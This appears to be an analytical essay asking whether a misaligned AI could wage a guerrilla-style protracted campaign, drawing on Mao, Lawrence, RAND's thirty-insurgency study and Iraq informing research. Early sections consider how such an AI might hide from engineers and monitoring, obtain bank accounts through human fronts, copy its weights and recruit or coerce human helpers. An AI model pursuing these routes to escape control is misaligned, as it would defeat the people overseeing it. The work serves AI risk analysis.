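# Popular support in guerrilla war, and whether an AI could build a human following

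## What guerrillas need from a population, and what an AI would need

In guerrilla warfare, small, lightly armed groups use ambushes, raids and other mobile tactics against a stronger opponent. It is usually part of an insurgency, a political and military struggle to displace a government or an occupying power. According to the US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012), insurgencies often last more than a decade. The weaker side rarely expects to win early, so it follows a protracted strategy of trying to survive and grow until the balance of strength changes. Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communists, taught that a weak force can do this only among people who sympathise with it, and his teaching became the standard doctrine of guerrilla war.

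Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence consider a different weak force, the misaligned AI. This is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose one acted against human interests while it still ran on a limited number of machines, all of which people owned and could switch off. Like guerrillas, it would have reasons to hide, wait and gather resources. But it would have no home village, no kin and no nation whose grievances it shared. Whether it could still use the guerrillas' strategy depends on what guerrillas get from a population and how much of that an AI would need.

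### Water, fish and two per cent

In 1937, the year Japan began its full-scale invasion of China, Mao urged Chinese political and military leaders in *On Guerrilla Warfare* to fight the invader with guerrillas as well as regular troops. He argued that guerrilla war comes from the mass of the people and "can neither exist nor flourish" without their sympathy and co-operation. He said it must fail if its political aims do not match what the people want.

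The comparison that made the book famous comes in the sixth chapter, where Mao answers the many people who thought that guerrillas could not last long behind enemy lines. He says they misunderstand how people and troops live together, because the people are like water and the troops are like the fish in it. In his view, only undisciplined troops make enemies of the people, and like fish out of water, those troops cannot live. A force could lose the people's support through bad manners, and the Communist armies' code of conduct, which Mao sets out just before this passage, is strikingly domestic. Soldiers must put back the door when they leave a house, roll up the bedding they slept on, return what they borrow and replace what they break.

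Mao's position in the book is less absolute than the slogan, because he accepts that guerrilla bands can form without popular sympathy. His examples are the units that the anti-Bolshevik commanders Denikin and Kolchak organised in Russia, and those that the Japanese and Italians raised in the countries they occupied. He writes that such bands are "easy to destroy" because they have no broad foundation in the people. So he is mainly claiming that guerrillas need popular support to last. They also need it to grow, since Mao did not believe that guerrillas could decide a war by themselves. He thought they had to develop gradually into regular forces and fight alongside the army.

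Mao also thought guerrillas had to work to win sympathy. Chinese villagers under Japanese occupation could already be called a constituency, meaning people whose interests or identity incline them to support a movement before it does anything to win them. Yet the first item on Mao's list of necessary steps is to arouse and organise the people.

T. E. Lawrence, a British officer who served with the Arab forces that rose against the Ottoman Turks in 1916, had asked less of the population. He calculated how many men the Turks would need to hold the area the Arabs wanted, perhaps 140,000 square miles. Because raiders might appear anywhere, the Turks would need a fortified post for every four square miles, with at least twenty men in each. That comes to 35,000 posts and 700,000 men, though in *The Evolution of a Revolt* (1920) Lawrence put the figure at about 600,000, which was more than the Turks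 could find.

The sum holds only while the garrison does not know where the raiders are. If local people told its commander where they were, he could leave most of those posts empty. This is why Lawrence said a rebellion must have a friendly population, "not actively friendly, but sympathetic to the point of ...". He concluded that a rebellion needs 2 per cent of the people active in a striking force and 98 per cent passively sympathetic.

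Lawrence cited no count to support these percentages. He also admitted that the revolt had not proved his theory, because a British offensive under General Allenby broke the Turkish army first. Besides a friendly population, the rebels needed a base that the enemy could not attack, an occupying army too small for the territory, mobility and time. His 98 per cent could do so little partly because an outside sponsor, Britain, supplied the revolt in place of the local population. The British fleet gave the Arab force food and water on its march up the Red Sea coast, and raiders rode out from the sea bases with six weeks' food on their saddles.

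### What "support" consists of

Mao and Lawrence both write of sympathy, but a guerrilla force needs practical support from the population: recruits, food and money, shelter, intelligence, and silence. Each causes a different problem when it is missing.

Recruits replace fighters who are killed, captured or exhausted, and a band can become an army only by recruiting. Lawrence's raiding force drew fresh men from each tribal district it entered. A force that finds no recruits shrinks with every fight. It may survive by avoiding fights, but it never reaches the point where the balance of forces shifts.

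Guerrillas run out of food before other supplies. Analysts for the US Government list food with medicine, shelter and intelligence among the things insurgents generally get from civilians. They treat arms and ammunition separately, because insurgents capture those, buy them on the black market or receive them from abroad. Hungry guerrillas must disperse or steal. Stealing feeds them briefly and gives every household they rob a reason to report them, which is why Mao's code forbids it. A force with money can buy food instead of stealing it.

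Shelter gives fighters somewhere to sleep, nurse their wounded and store weapons. Without it, they must live in forests or mountains, far from the people they hope to win over. Intelligence about the enemy lets a small force choose its fights and avoid walking into patrols. Lawrence wanted to attack only where the enemy was absent, so he needed faultless knowledge of Turkish positions, and he claimed to put more effort into getting it than any other staff he had seen.

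Much of this help comes from people who do not fight. The US Army Special Operations Command's *Unconventional Warfare Pocket Guide* calls them the "auxiliary" and describes them as part-time volunteers who procure supplies, give early warning, carry messages and manage safe houses. They are useful because they hold normal positions in the community, such as clerk or lorry driver, and so their presence does not arouse suspicion.

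A hidden force needs silence from nearly everyone who sees it, but it needs other kinds of help from only a few people. A few farmers can feed a small band and one doctor can treat it, but one informer can give it away to the authorities even if the rest of the village keeps quiet. This difference explains Lawrence's lopsided percentages. When someone informs, the stronger army learns where to strike and can use its strength.

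The word "support" also has two meanings here. Popular support is a preference among the people of the contested area that one side should win. Tangible support is what a force actually receives. *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), a summary of work at the American research organisation RAND, lists personnel, materiel, financing, intelligence and sanctuary as tangible support. It reports that where the two kinds of support differed, the side with tangible support won. Villagers behind a military cordon may want the guerrillas to win but have no way to send them food, while fear may lead other villagers to feed guerrillas they hate.

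Supporters of a guerrilla force can be active, meaning they fight, supply or spy for it, or passive, meaning they only refrain from reporting it. Passive support is weak evidence of what people want, because outsiders may be unable to tell loyalty from fear. Analysts for the US Government take a population's refusal to provide intelligence as a sign of "genuine or forced" support, and note that fear and intimidation can win the acquiescence of many.

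In the 1960s, two RAND researchers, the economist Charles Wolf and the political scientist Nathan Leites, developed a rival account. Wolf denied that a successful insurgency needs popular support, as Arsenault (2020) recounts in *Revisiting an Alternative Approach to Fighting Small Wars*. He and Leites treated an insurgency as a system that turns recruits, food, money, weapons and information into attacks. On this view, the government and its allies should make those inputs scarcer and more expensive, and worry less about what villagers feel.

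Leites and Wolf (1970) argue in *Rebellion and Authority* that people choose sides by weighing what they stand to gain and lose. Feelings still matter, because they affect how much payment or threat it takes to get someone's help. A villager who favours the rebels will help for little or nothing. The more he dislikes them, the larger the payment or the worse the threat has to be. Popular support therefore lets rebels get every input with less payment or threat, but it isn't strictly necessary for any of them. Wolf also reasons that the more men a force compels to join, the harder it becomes to attract volunteers. Leites and Wolf add that the population providing the inputs can be quite small, and they count payment as a form of persuasion, alongside ideology and education. Both points matter for a force that starts with no friends but may have money.

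### What an AI might need from people

The table sets the things a misaligned AI might want from people beside the nearest thing a guerrilla needs.

| An AI's possible need | A guerrilla's nearest need | Match |
|---|---|---|
| People to power, repair and replace its hardware | Food and medicine | Same function, far larger workforce |
| People to do physical tasks | Active supporters | Close, until robots can do the work |
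| Legal identity and bank accounts | Money | Partial |
| Information | Intelligence | Close, though an AI can read much of it online |
| Silence | Silence | Close, with different witnesses |
| Political protection | Legal parties, friendly governments | Close |
| More copies of itself | Recruits | None |

An AI would depend on people most heavily for its hardware. The research group AI Impacts described this dependence in an essay written before the current generation of systems. AI runs on specialised chips that last about five to seven years. Crews maintain the electricity grid that powers the chips, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of that supply chain relies on skills that engineers learn by apprenticeship and never write down. An AI that killed these people would doom itself. It might try to persuade or enslave them instead, but they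 live all over the world, and winning all of them over looks much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asked in January 2026 what an AI population would have to do for itself if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch them into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. People do a great deal of that work now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. If automation cut the number to thousands or hundreds, she argued, a few coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal. Lee doubts that it will fall that far, because robots may do 99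 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile.

Hardly any of those tens of millions are supporters in Mao's sense. A power station technician helps keep an AI running, but does so for wages and doesn't know which programs use the electricity. So an AI can receive tangible support from people who have no preference for it, as long as the owners of the machines allow it to run or don't notice it. Once they notice and object, they can cut the power, and a bank can freeze the account that pays for the servers. The AI would then need people who knowingly help it, or who at least keep quiet about it.

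An AI would face a problem with money that guerrillas do not. An AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending messages or payments as well as answer questions, can operate a bank account. Opening one is harder, because banks ask for an identifiable person or company, and software is not a legal person. While a guerrilla can appear in person, perhaps with false papers, an AI would need a human to lend it a name, whether or not that person knew an AI would be using it.

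The witnesses also differ, because villagers see guerrillas walk past, while the people who could notice a hidden AI are engineers who read logs, data-centre staff who find an unexplained load, bank clerks, and anyone who receives its messages. There are fewer of them than there are villagers in a province, but looking for irregularities is often part of their job, and they have monitoring software whose alerts don't depend on anyone's sympathy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to exterminate humanity: adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade humans to help and hide its actions for long enough, and then carry on with no humans to support it. But extinction is the extreme case, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems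 could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them. An AI that aimed only to survive would need even less.

Political protection means having people who would argue, vote or go to court to keep an AI running. It matters most to a system that operates openly on its developer's machines, because that system can't hide and runs only as long as it is allowed to.

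Guerrillas need recruits to grow in number, but an AI could copy itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has divided this ability into component skills, which include getting hold of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), installing them on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power. A band of a hundred guerrillas that wants to double must win over a hundred more people, any of whom may later go home or change sides. An AI running as a hundred copies must find computing power for a hundred more, and the new copies would presumably share the aims of the old ones. But human recruits also do physical work, are familiar to local people, and have useful contacts, such as a cousin in the police. An AI would still need people to provide these things.

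### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that a misaligned AI could not fight a guerrilla's long war runs as follows.

1. A protracted strategy needs a supporting population.
2. A misaligned AI has no such population.
3. It cannot build one.
4. It has no substitute for one.

The AI therefore cannot use protracted strategies. It could still attempt a sudden attack that succeeds or fails within days, since the argument applies only to a weak side that has to hold out for a long time.

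The argument needs step 4 only if step 1 is read loosely. On a strict reading, a guerrilla force cannot exist without popular sympathy, so no substitute is possible. On a looser reading, a protracted strategy needs recruits, food, shelter, intelligence and silence, which weak forces usually get from a sympathetic population. An AI might get them elsewhere, so step 4 becomes the hardest part of the argument to defend.

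The strict reading of step 1 is false if even one insurgency lasted for years and won much of what it fought for while most people in the contested area wanted it to lose. Refuting the looser reading would take several insurgencies in which popular support made no difference to how well the force supplied and hid itself. For both readings, the evidence of support has to come from something other than the outcome. Mao is open to criticism here because he sorts guerrilla wars by whether they accord with "the laws of historical development". If victory decides which wars accord with those laws, no war can count as a counterexample.

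Evidence against step 2 would be a constituency, meaning people whose interests or identity incline them towards an AI before it has done anything for them. Opinion surveys can look for such people, but telling a pollster that machines should rule is much less risky than hiding one from the police. Lawrence's percentages are another reason not to read too much into a survey, which may well find 2 per cent who favour almost anything. The other 98 per cent must see something and not report it, and such people are much harder to find.

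Step 3 would fail if AI systems could get people to act for them, and to keep acting once they knew they were serving an AI. Insurgents have believed they could build a following from very little. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, for example, taught that a small armed band could itself create the conditions for a revolution. An AI would have to build its following with conversation, money or companionship. Leites and Wolf held that payment is a form of persuasion. If so, hired helpers count as a following for as long as the money lasts. Changed answers on a questionnaire would be weak evidence against this step. The evidence would be much stronger if someone carried, signed or hid something for an AI at some personal sacrifice.

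Either a sponsor or sufficient automation could defeat step 4. A government or company that gave a misaligned AI machines, electricity and legal cover would support it as the British fleet supported the Arab revolt. Automation would reduce the number of people whose help the AI needs. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it cannot do without, and repeat the count over time. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, step 4 would be much weaker, even if public opinion of AI had not changed.

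## Popular support and supplies in thirty insurgencies

Mao and Lawrence each drew their doctrine largely from the war they were fighting. If long guerrilla wars need popular support, the rule should hold in other wars too, including those in which most people wanted the rebels to lose. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill of RAND, provides evidence to test this. It is the full study behind the finding that tangible support mattered more than popular support, and it covers the 30 most recent completed insurgencies, all fought entirely between 1978 and 2008. Governments won 8 and lost 22.

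Some of the wars in those totals had no clear winner. Nine of the 22 government defeats were compromises in which the researchers thought the rebels came off better. Cambodia counts as a defeat because the government that Vietnam had installed lost power in an election, though the main rebel force, the Khmer Rouge, gained little from the peace either. El Salvador, where the government reformed itself and reached a settlement with the rebels, counts as a government win.

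### How the researchers scored support

For each war, one researcher read the English-language histories and answered 76 yes-or-no questions. Because tactics and alliances change, the team divided every war into two to five phases. The main results come from the decisive phase, which was the last one in all but three wars.

The measure of popular support was one yes-or-no question, whether most people in the area of conflict wanted the government's side to win. A yes means that the rebels lacked majority sympathy, but a no could mean that the population favoured the rebels, was evenly divided or did not care.

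The researchers measured tangible support with ten yes-or-no questions about whether the rebels' supplies had suffered. Four were about whether the government had disrupted the rebels' recruiting, access to equipment, intelligence and finances. Three were about whether help from inside the country, help from outside it and traffic across the border had fallen sharply. The last three were about whether the rebels' costs had risen, whether they had largely lost the ability to replace what they used, and whether they could no longer keep up the size of their force. The researchers treated three or more yeses as a serious disruption.

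None of the ten questions covers whether villagers tell the army about the rebels, so the supply score doesn't reflect it. The researchers list tolerance among the things insurgents need, but their question about intelligence concerns what the rebels learn about the army.

### What the scores showed

All 8 governments that won had disrupted at least three of the ten supply factors, while none of the 22 that lost had disrupted more than two. Popular support matched the outcomes less closely.

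| Situation in the decisive phase | Government won | Government lost |
|---|---|---|
| Most people wanted the government to win | 6 | 3 |
| No such majority | 2 | 19 |
| Government disrupted three or more supply factors | 8 | 0 |
| Government disrupted two or fewer | 0 | 22 |

Popular support still predicts the outcome of 25 of the 30 wars, if the government is expected to win when a majority supports it and lose otherwise. If popular support were unrelated to the outcome, a match at least this good would occur about three times in a thousand. In those 25 wars, the governments with majority support were also the ones that cut the rebels' supplies. The claim that supplies matter more than popular support therefore depends on the other five wars.

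In three of these, the government had majority support and lost. Moldova fought pro-Russian separatists in its Transdniester region from 1990 to 1992. Russia's 14th Army, which was based there, armed the separatists heavily and helped them fight, and the region has run its own affairs ever since. In Rwanda, the government and most of the population were Hutu. The rebels were the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi force that invaded from Uganda in 1990. French and Rwandan troops drove them back, but they turned to guerrilla war and forced the government to agree to share power. In 1994 Hutu extremists took control of the government and began a genocide against Tutsis and moderate Hutus. France withheld direct military help from the government, and the rebels took the capital against little opposition.

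The third such war was in Tajikistan, where an alliance of democrats, nationalists and Islamists lost the capital and kept fighting from bases in Afghanistan. The government, which relied on Russian troops, made large concessions in 1997 after Russia and Uzbekistan decided that it should.

Turkey and Croatia won without majority support in the area of conflict. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, had built a following among Turkey's Kurds, partly because the state treated them harshly. Turkish forces cut the guerrillas off from the mountain villages, pursued them into the mountains and worked to stop help from crossing the border. They captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, through a deal with his foreign hosts. In Croatia, Serb rebels held an enclave. Serbia backed them until its leader, Slobodan Milosevic, shifted his support to the war in Bosnia. The Croatian army, rebuilt with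 American help, overran the rebels in two offensives in 1995.

RAND's researchers conclude from these five wars that the population decides the outcome of an insurgency only where it is the rebels' main supplier. Where supplies come from abroad, a government also has to attack the foreign source.

That is a sensible reading of Moldova and Croatia. It is less convincing for Tajikistan, because the same study describes the government as alienating the population with indiscriminate violence and ignoring its needs, which casts doubt on whether most people wanted it to win. Rwanda fits, but supplies from abroad only partly explain the outcome there. The army collapsed while its leaders were organising mass murder and their main ally stood aside.

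### Could the perfect split be an artefact?

Luck is an implausible explanation for this result. If supply scores were unrelated to outcomes, the chance that the eight winning governments would have the eight highest scores would be about one in 5.9 million. The researchers chose the cut-off of three after looking at the scores, but a cut-off can separate winners from losers only if every winner scored higher than every loser. They also tested 20 approaches to counterinsurgency, including cutting supplies, but allowing for that raises the chance of such a result only to about one in 290,000.

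The scoring is more open to doubt. Whoever scored a war's supplies knew how it had ended. The team met regularly to agree on what counted as a yes, but no second person scored the same war independently, because reading all the histories twice would have cost too much. In an appendix on possible criticisms, the authors accept that some of their judgements are probably wrong but argue that the findings are strong enough to hold anyway. That argument works for random errors, which would weaken a pattern, but not for hindsight, which biases the scores in one direction. Historians of a failed rebellion look for what it ran short of, so anyone scoring the war from their books will find shortages.

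Rebels may also lose recruits and supplies because they are already losing the war. Young men avoid a rebellion that looks finished, and foreign backers stop sending money to it. Two of the ten questions, on whether the rebels could maintain their numbers and replace what they used, come close to asking whether they were losing. The researchers chose not to test amnesties because they could not tell whether amnesties ended insurgencies or dying insurgencies made amnesties succeed. The study's appendix says that some other factors may have the same problem and that the study makes no strong causal claims.

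The ten questions also overlap. When a sponsor withdraws, outside help falls, traffic across the border falls and the rebels can no longer replace their losses, so a single event can earn a government three points. In Croatia, the order of events is fairly clear. Milosevic turned to Bosnia because the Serbs were doing well there, and the two offensives that ended the Croatian rebellion came later. At least in that war, the loss of supplies seems to have helped cause the defeat.

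Because the researchers divided the wars into phases, a stricter test could check whether cutting supplies in one phase predicts who has the upper hand in the next. This is worth trying because in 21 of the 30 wars, the eventual loser had been ahead at the end of at least one phase.

The way the 30 wars were chosen is another problem, and it matters more for guerrilla doctrine than for advice to governments. They come from a list of 89 compiled by Martin Libicki, another RAND researcher, which includes only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year on average. A band whose neighbours report it to the police in its first month doesn't last long enough to be listed. All 30 insurgencies had therefore survived the stage at which a lack of popular support should be most dangerous, so the study probably understates how much a new movement needs that support.

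The sample also leaves out wars that had not ended, which removes some of the longest. Wars in the sample lasted 8.2 years on average, compared with 12.3 for all the finished wars on Libicki's list. Some endings were also provisional. The study counts Turkey as a government victory in 1999, but fighting with the PKK had resumed by the time the study came out.

Another measure besides supplies also separated winners from losers perfectly. The researchers listed 15 good practices, such as providing basic services and avoiding needless damage, and 12 bad ones, such as looting and collective punishment. For each government, they subtracted the number of bad practices from the number of good ones. Every winner scored at least plus 5, and every loser scored zero or below. The researchers wrote that good practices "run in packs". Governments that cut off supplies were usually also competent, lawful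 and reasonably well liked.

To find out which practice mattered most, the team used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that treats each war as a row of yes-or-no answers. A computer looks for the smallest combinations of answers that account for every outcome, and it found 16 that did so equally well. Disrupting supplies was the only approach that accounted for every outcome by itself, and this remained true when the team set stricter standards for the others. But a journal version of the study, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012), still puts first the finding that the practices come in packs. Because so many practices occurred together, 30 wars are too few to show how much each one contributed.

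### Sponsors in place of a population

A larger set of wars supports the point about foreign backers. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) analysed 89 insurgencies and reported that losing a state sponsor cripples an insurgency and typically leads to its defeat. Inconsistent backing also tended to come before defeat, for both governments and rebels. This evidence isn't fully independent, since the 30 wars came from Libicki's list of 89. Some sponsors surely also leave because their clients are already losing.

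A sponsor can sustain a rebellion that the local population could not or would not support on its own, which is why losing the sponsor does so much damage. A foreign government can end its support for reasons unrelated to the war, and a force that depends on that support can then lose everything. Croatia's Serb rebels were defeated after Belgrade dropped them, even though they still had local sympathy.

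Foreign supplies can also change how rebels treat local people. The separatists in Senegal's Casamance region began with local grievances and local support. In the early 1990s they began receiving help from the Gambia and Guinea-Bissau, and according to RAND's case history, this led them to step up their violence and turn on the population. The government then repaired its relations with both neighbours and worked to win over the people the rebels had alienated. By the end the rebels had lost much of their foreign and local support, and most of them settled with the government.

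A sponsor helps a protracted strategy mainly by giving the insurgents time. The Contras, who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s, received American training, weapons and money. According to the researchers, this kept them from defeat just long enough for politics to work in their favour, and in 1990 an American-backed candidate won the presidency. But time alone helps insurgents less than guerrilla doctrine suggests. Connable and Libicki found that modern insurgencies last about ten years and that the government's chances of winning rise slightly the longer they continue.

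Money can partly replace a sponsor. In Sierra Leone the rebels killed, raped and mutilated civilians, and used money from diamond sales to pay fighters and buy sophisticated weapons. They lasted from 1991 to 2002, when a large United Nations force and a British-led effort ended the war. Uganda's Allied Democratic Forces also attacked civilians brutally, and received help from Congo and Sudan. The government ended that insurgency in 2000, after 14 years, partly by attacking the rebels' rear bases in Congo. Both groups lost, but they lasted longer than the average insurgency in the study.

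RAND extended the work in 2013 to all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010, in two volumes that replace most of the 2010 study. The new sample includes the wars of decolonisation, which answers the complaint that the first was too recent. Christopher Paul, the lead author, still concluded that governments need to restrict tangible support for insurgents. He explained in *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* that they have usually done this by persuading local people to give less while using border controls or diplomacy to reduce help from abroad. Because persuasion is part of this approach, his conclusion doesn't imply that local people's opinions are irrelevant.

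### The quarrel over hearts and minds

These results seem to vindicate Charles Wolf, the RAND economist who denied that successful insurgencies need popular support. Wolf published *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965) as the United States was sending combat troops to Vietnam. In it he attacked the dominant doctrine in Washington, that governments should win people back from the rebels by improving their lives, especially in the countryside. Wolf thought this a worthy aim but "too broad and too ambitious" to guide a counterinsurgency programme (quoted in Arsenault). He wanted measures that changed what people did. For example, a government could pay rewards for killing guerrillas, or offer deserters an amnesty and the capital to start a business.

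Wolf, writing with Nathan Leites, put the disagreement in economic terms. Hearts-and-minds theorists studied the demand for rebellion, meaning how many people wanted one, while Leites and Wolf studied the supply, meaning how easily rebels could get what they needed. People in two provinces might resent the government equally, but in one province a road and a garrison cut the villages off from the hills. Demand is the same in both, but rebels in the province with the garrison will find it much harder to fight.

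Leites and Wolf's list of an insurgency's inputs gives a sympathetic population more importance than their reputation suggests. In their account, recruits, information, shelter and food almost always come from inside the country, while trained organisers, publicity, equipment and the first funds often come from outside. On this view, a foreign sponsor normally adds to local help and cannot fully replace it. Rwanda and Tajikistan are exceptions because the rebels had bases across the border, where they could eat and sleep.

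Leites and Wolf also explained why popular opinion and success go together. In their account, successful rebels persuade people that the authorities are unjust and certain to lose. If people back the likely winner, popular support in the decisive phase of a war may be a result of winning, just as good supplies may be. Both of RAND's measures have this problem, which makes it even harder to say that one kind of support matters more than the other.

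Some researchers at RAND disagreed with Leites and Wolf. Austin Long traces the argument in *On "Other War"* (2006), a review of five decades of RAND research. Defenders of hearts and minds believed that a government had to protect people and convince them that it was working for their benefit. Others objected that coercion meant to deter rebellion could produce more rebels, which would then require still more coercion. A democracy with moral and political limits on its use of force might not be able to win such an escalating conflict.

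The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a related point in *Comments on the Wolf-Leites Manuscript* (1968). He warned that if the aim is only to make it harder to help rebels, the logic leads towards making the population so poor that it has nothing left to give them. He noted that many people saw defoliation as a step in that direction, and he thought the war's wider disruption of the economy might really be one. Such a policy harms the people whom the war is meant to protect, and the government may lose its friends abroad. He argued that if a government has to use force, it should do so under rules of law that preserve its legitimacy. Rebels who hope to govern have a similar reason to choose their targets carefully.

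Yet Wohlstetter agreed with Leites and Wolf that guerrillas do not need majority support, which is the point that matters most for guerrilla doctrine. They had quoted a journalist's claim that guerrillas could not have grown so numerous without the support of most of the peasantry, and Wohlstetter told them the claim was false. He wanted a finer count that distinguished people who are inert, people who oppose the government without liking the rebels, and people who like the rebels but do nothing for them. He suspected that several of these proportions were critical, even if majority support was not.

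In RAND's study of 30 insurgencies, all eight winning governments and only two of the 22 losing ones met the test for raising the rebels' costs. Seven winners and three losers met the test for legitimacy, so the study supports the two schools almost equally. The evidence on coercion favors its critics. Twenty governments used both escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase, and 18 of them lost. The two that won, Turkey and Croatia, also did many other things well. Repression often worked for a while, and 14 of the losing governments had used it to gain the upper hand in an earlier phase. Governments already in trouble may be quicker to use repression, which could explain part of its link with defeat.

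### What happens to step 1

A single clear counterexample would disprove the strict claim that a protracted strategy needs a supporting population, and Rwanda is the best candidate among the 30. The Patriotic Front fought for four years and took the whole country, though most Rwandans plausibly wanted it to lose. Moldova and Tajikistan are weaker candidates because Moldova's war was short and the scoring of Tajikistan is doubtful. Unless the researchers misjudged Rwanda as well, a force can win without majority support.

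But the Patriotic Front did have a constituency in the Tutsi refugees, who cared about its fight for their right to return home before it had won a battle. Moldova's separatists had ethnic kin in the Russian army nearby. These wars show that a movement can do without majority support, but not that it can start with no supporters, which would be an AI's position if step 2 is right.

The looser reading, that sympathisers are only the usual source of what a weak force needs, fits the evidence better. The two kinds of support coincided in 25 of the 30 wars, as expected on this reading, and the rebels who won without a majority had a foreign army or a base abroad to compensate. Step 1 is therefore easier to defend as the claim that a protracted strategy needs a source of supplies that the opponent cannot cut off. A population is the most common source, but a sponsor can provide much of what a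 population would, so the argument against a long AI campaign also needs step 4.

Guerrillas need civilians not to inform on them, and this is the one need on which these wars provide little evidence. Rebels based in Uganda or Afghanistan, or beside a friendly Russian army, did not have to hide for years among people who wanted them caught. Renamo in Mozambique, which lived off villagers it terrorised, comes closer to that situation. A force with no safe base has to worry about informers even if a sponsor feeds and arms it well.

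## Civilian informing in Iraq

A hidden force can replace lost food, recruits or sponsors, but it cannot take back what an informer has told the army. RAND's study of thirty wars did not measure how often civilians informed. The war that followed the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 provides better evidence, because researchers later obtained detailed military records of attacks, aid spending and telephone tips.

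The American-led Coalition could reach any part of Iraq and had far more firepower than the insurgents, but it had difficulty knowing whom to pursue. Many Iraqis could have identified the insurgents. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, quote a Shia sheikh who told Sunni colleagues on a town council in 2006, "Some of you know who they are." That spring, several local leaders in the mainly Sunni province of Anbar began sharing what they knew with the Coalition. After a short rise, attacks there fell steadily until the end of 2007. However, Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, note that some analysts think Anbar's insurgents themselves changed sides, in which case the insurgency would have lost fighters as well as secrecy.

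### A game with three players

Berman, an economist, and his two co-authors, both political scientists, model informing as a four-stage game between rebels, a government and a community.

1. The community has some leaning towards rebel rule, *n*, which neither side knows exactly.
2. The government decides how much force to use and how many local services, *g*, to provide. At the same time, the rebels decide how much violence, *v*, to attempt against it.
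3. The community sees what both sides have done and decides how much to tell the government.
4. Either the government or the rebels gain control of the area.

The government's chance of controlling an area is the effectiveness of its force multiplied by the information it receives, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If either is zero, the chance of control is also zero, so even the strongest army cannot win an area where nobody gives it information.

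Under government control, the community gets services worth *g* but dislikes the government by *n*, the extent to which it leans towards the rebels, so its gain is *g* − *n*. Under rebel control, it gets no services and suffers harm *v* from the fighting, so its gain is −*v*. It therefore informs when *n* is less than *g* + *v*.

Suppose both sides know only that *n* lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. If *g* and *v* are both 2, the community informs when *n* is below 4, so the probability of informing is 40 per cent. If the rebels double their violence, the probability rises to 60 per cent. They attempt more damage but are more likely to lose the area, and their attacks fail if they lose it, so they have a reason to attack less than their weapons would allow. If the government provides more services, informing becomes more likely at every level of violence. An extra attack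 is then worth less to the rebels, so they attempt fewer.

The result depends on services stopping when the rebels take over, since a village that keeps its clinic either way has no reason to inform to protect it. A survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan gives this assumption some support, as 61 per cent said they would halt a project if local people moved towards the insurgents. The basic model also assumes that informers are anonymous. A government could pay informers instead of providing services, but private rewards might reveal who they are. Although the model treats the community as one decision-maker, Berman and colleagues point out that its results require only one member to inform.

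### What small projects did to violence

To test the model, the researchers compared attacks and aid in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. They had records of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces, and of nearly 30,000 small projects worth about $3.1 billion. American commanders paid for most of the projects from a fund for local needs.

Commanders sent more of the money to violent places, as the model predicts they should, so districts that received more of it also had more attacks. The researchers therefore looked at changes within each district from one half-year to the next and allowed for existing trends. From 2007 onwards, each additional dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, compared with an average of 58.6 for the whole study period. For 2004 to 2006 they found no clear effect.

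They attribute the improvement to a change of tactics in 2007, when American troops moved out of large bases, patrolled more on foot and learned what local people wanted. The results by project size support this. Projects of up to $50,000, which local units could approve with less paperwork, reduced attacks six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones did. The big reconstruction programmes, which took about nine-tenths of the money, did not reduce attacks.

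This is fairly good evidence that the small projects reduced violence, but only indirect evidence that informing was the reason. Extra troops also arrived in 2007, though the result held when the researchers left out Baghdad, where most of those troops went. The projects were not assigned at random, so commanders might have started them where they expected a few quiet months. Berman and colleagues also concede that aid could have worked by easing grievances, creating jobs or winning over local leaders. Jobs seem the least likely explanation, because districts with higher unemployment had fewer attacks.

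### Civilian deaths and telephone tips

Condra and Shapiro studied how Iraqis reacted when either side killed civilians by accident, relying on the fact that it is largely luck whether a stray bullet hits a bystander. They compared civilian deaths in each district with the number of insurgent attacks a week later. Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro argue that people told the Coalition less in the first case and more in the second.

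The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The main calculation gives about 0.003 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each civilian the Coalition killed. A second method, which matches districts with similar recent histories of violence, gives 0.16, roughly sixty times as many. With that method, the fall in attacks after insurgents kill civilians is too small to distinguish from zero.

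The pattern does not hold in every war. Condra and Shapiro cite Jason Lyall's finding that random shelling of Chechen villages reduced later insurgent activity there. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found no short-run effect of civilian deaths on violence in Afghanistan. It did find a slower reaction, which suggested that the deaths helped insurgents recruit and counted against informing as the explanation.

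None of these studies could count informers, because the records were secret. The US military later released weekly figures for useful tips in 13 Iraqi provinces, covering about a year from June 2007. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used them to test the explanation directly. A typical province produced 24 useful tips a week. That number fell by about 0.8 the following week for each civilian the Coalition killed, and rose by about 0.5 for each one the insurgents killed.

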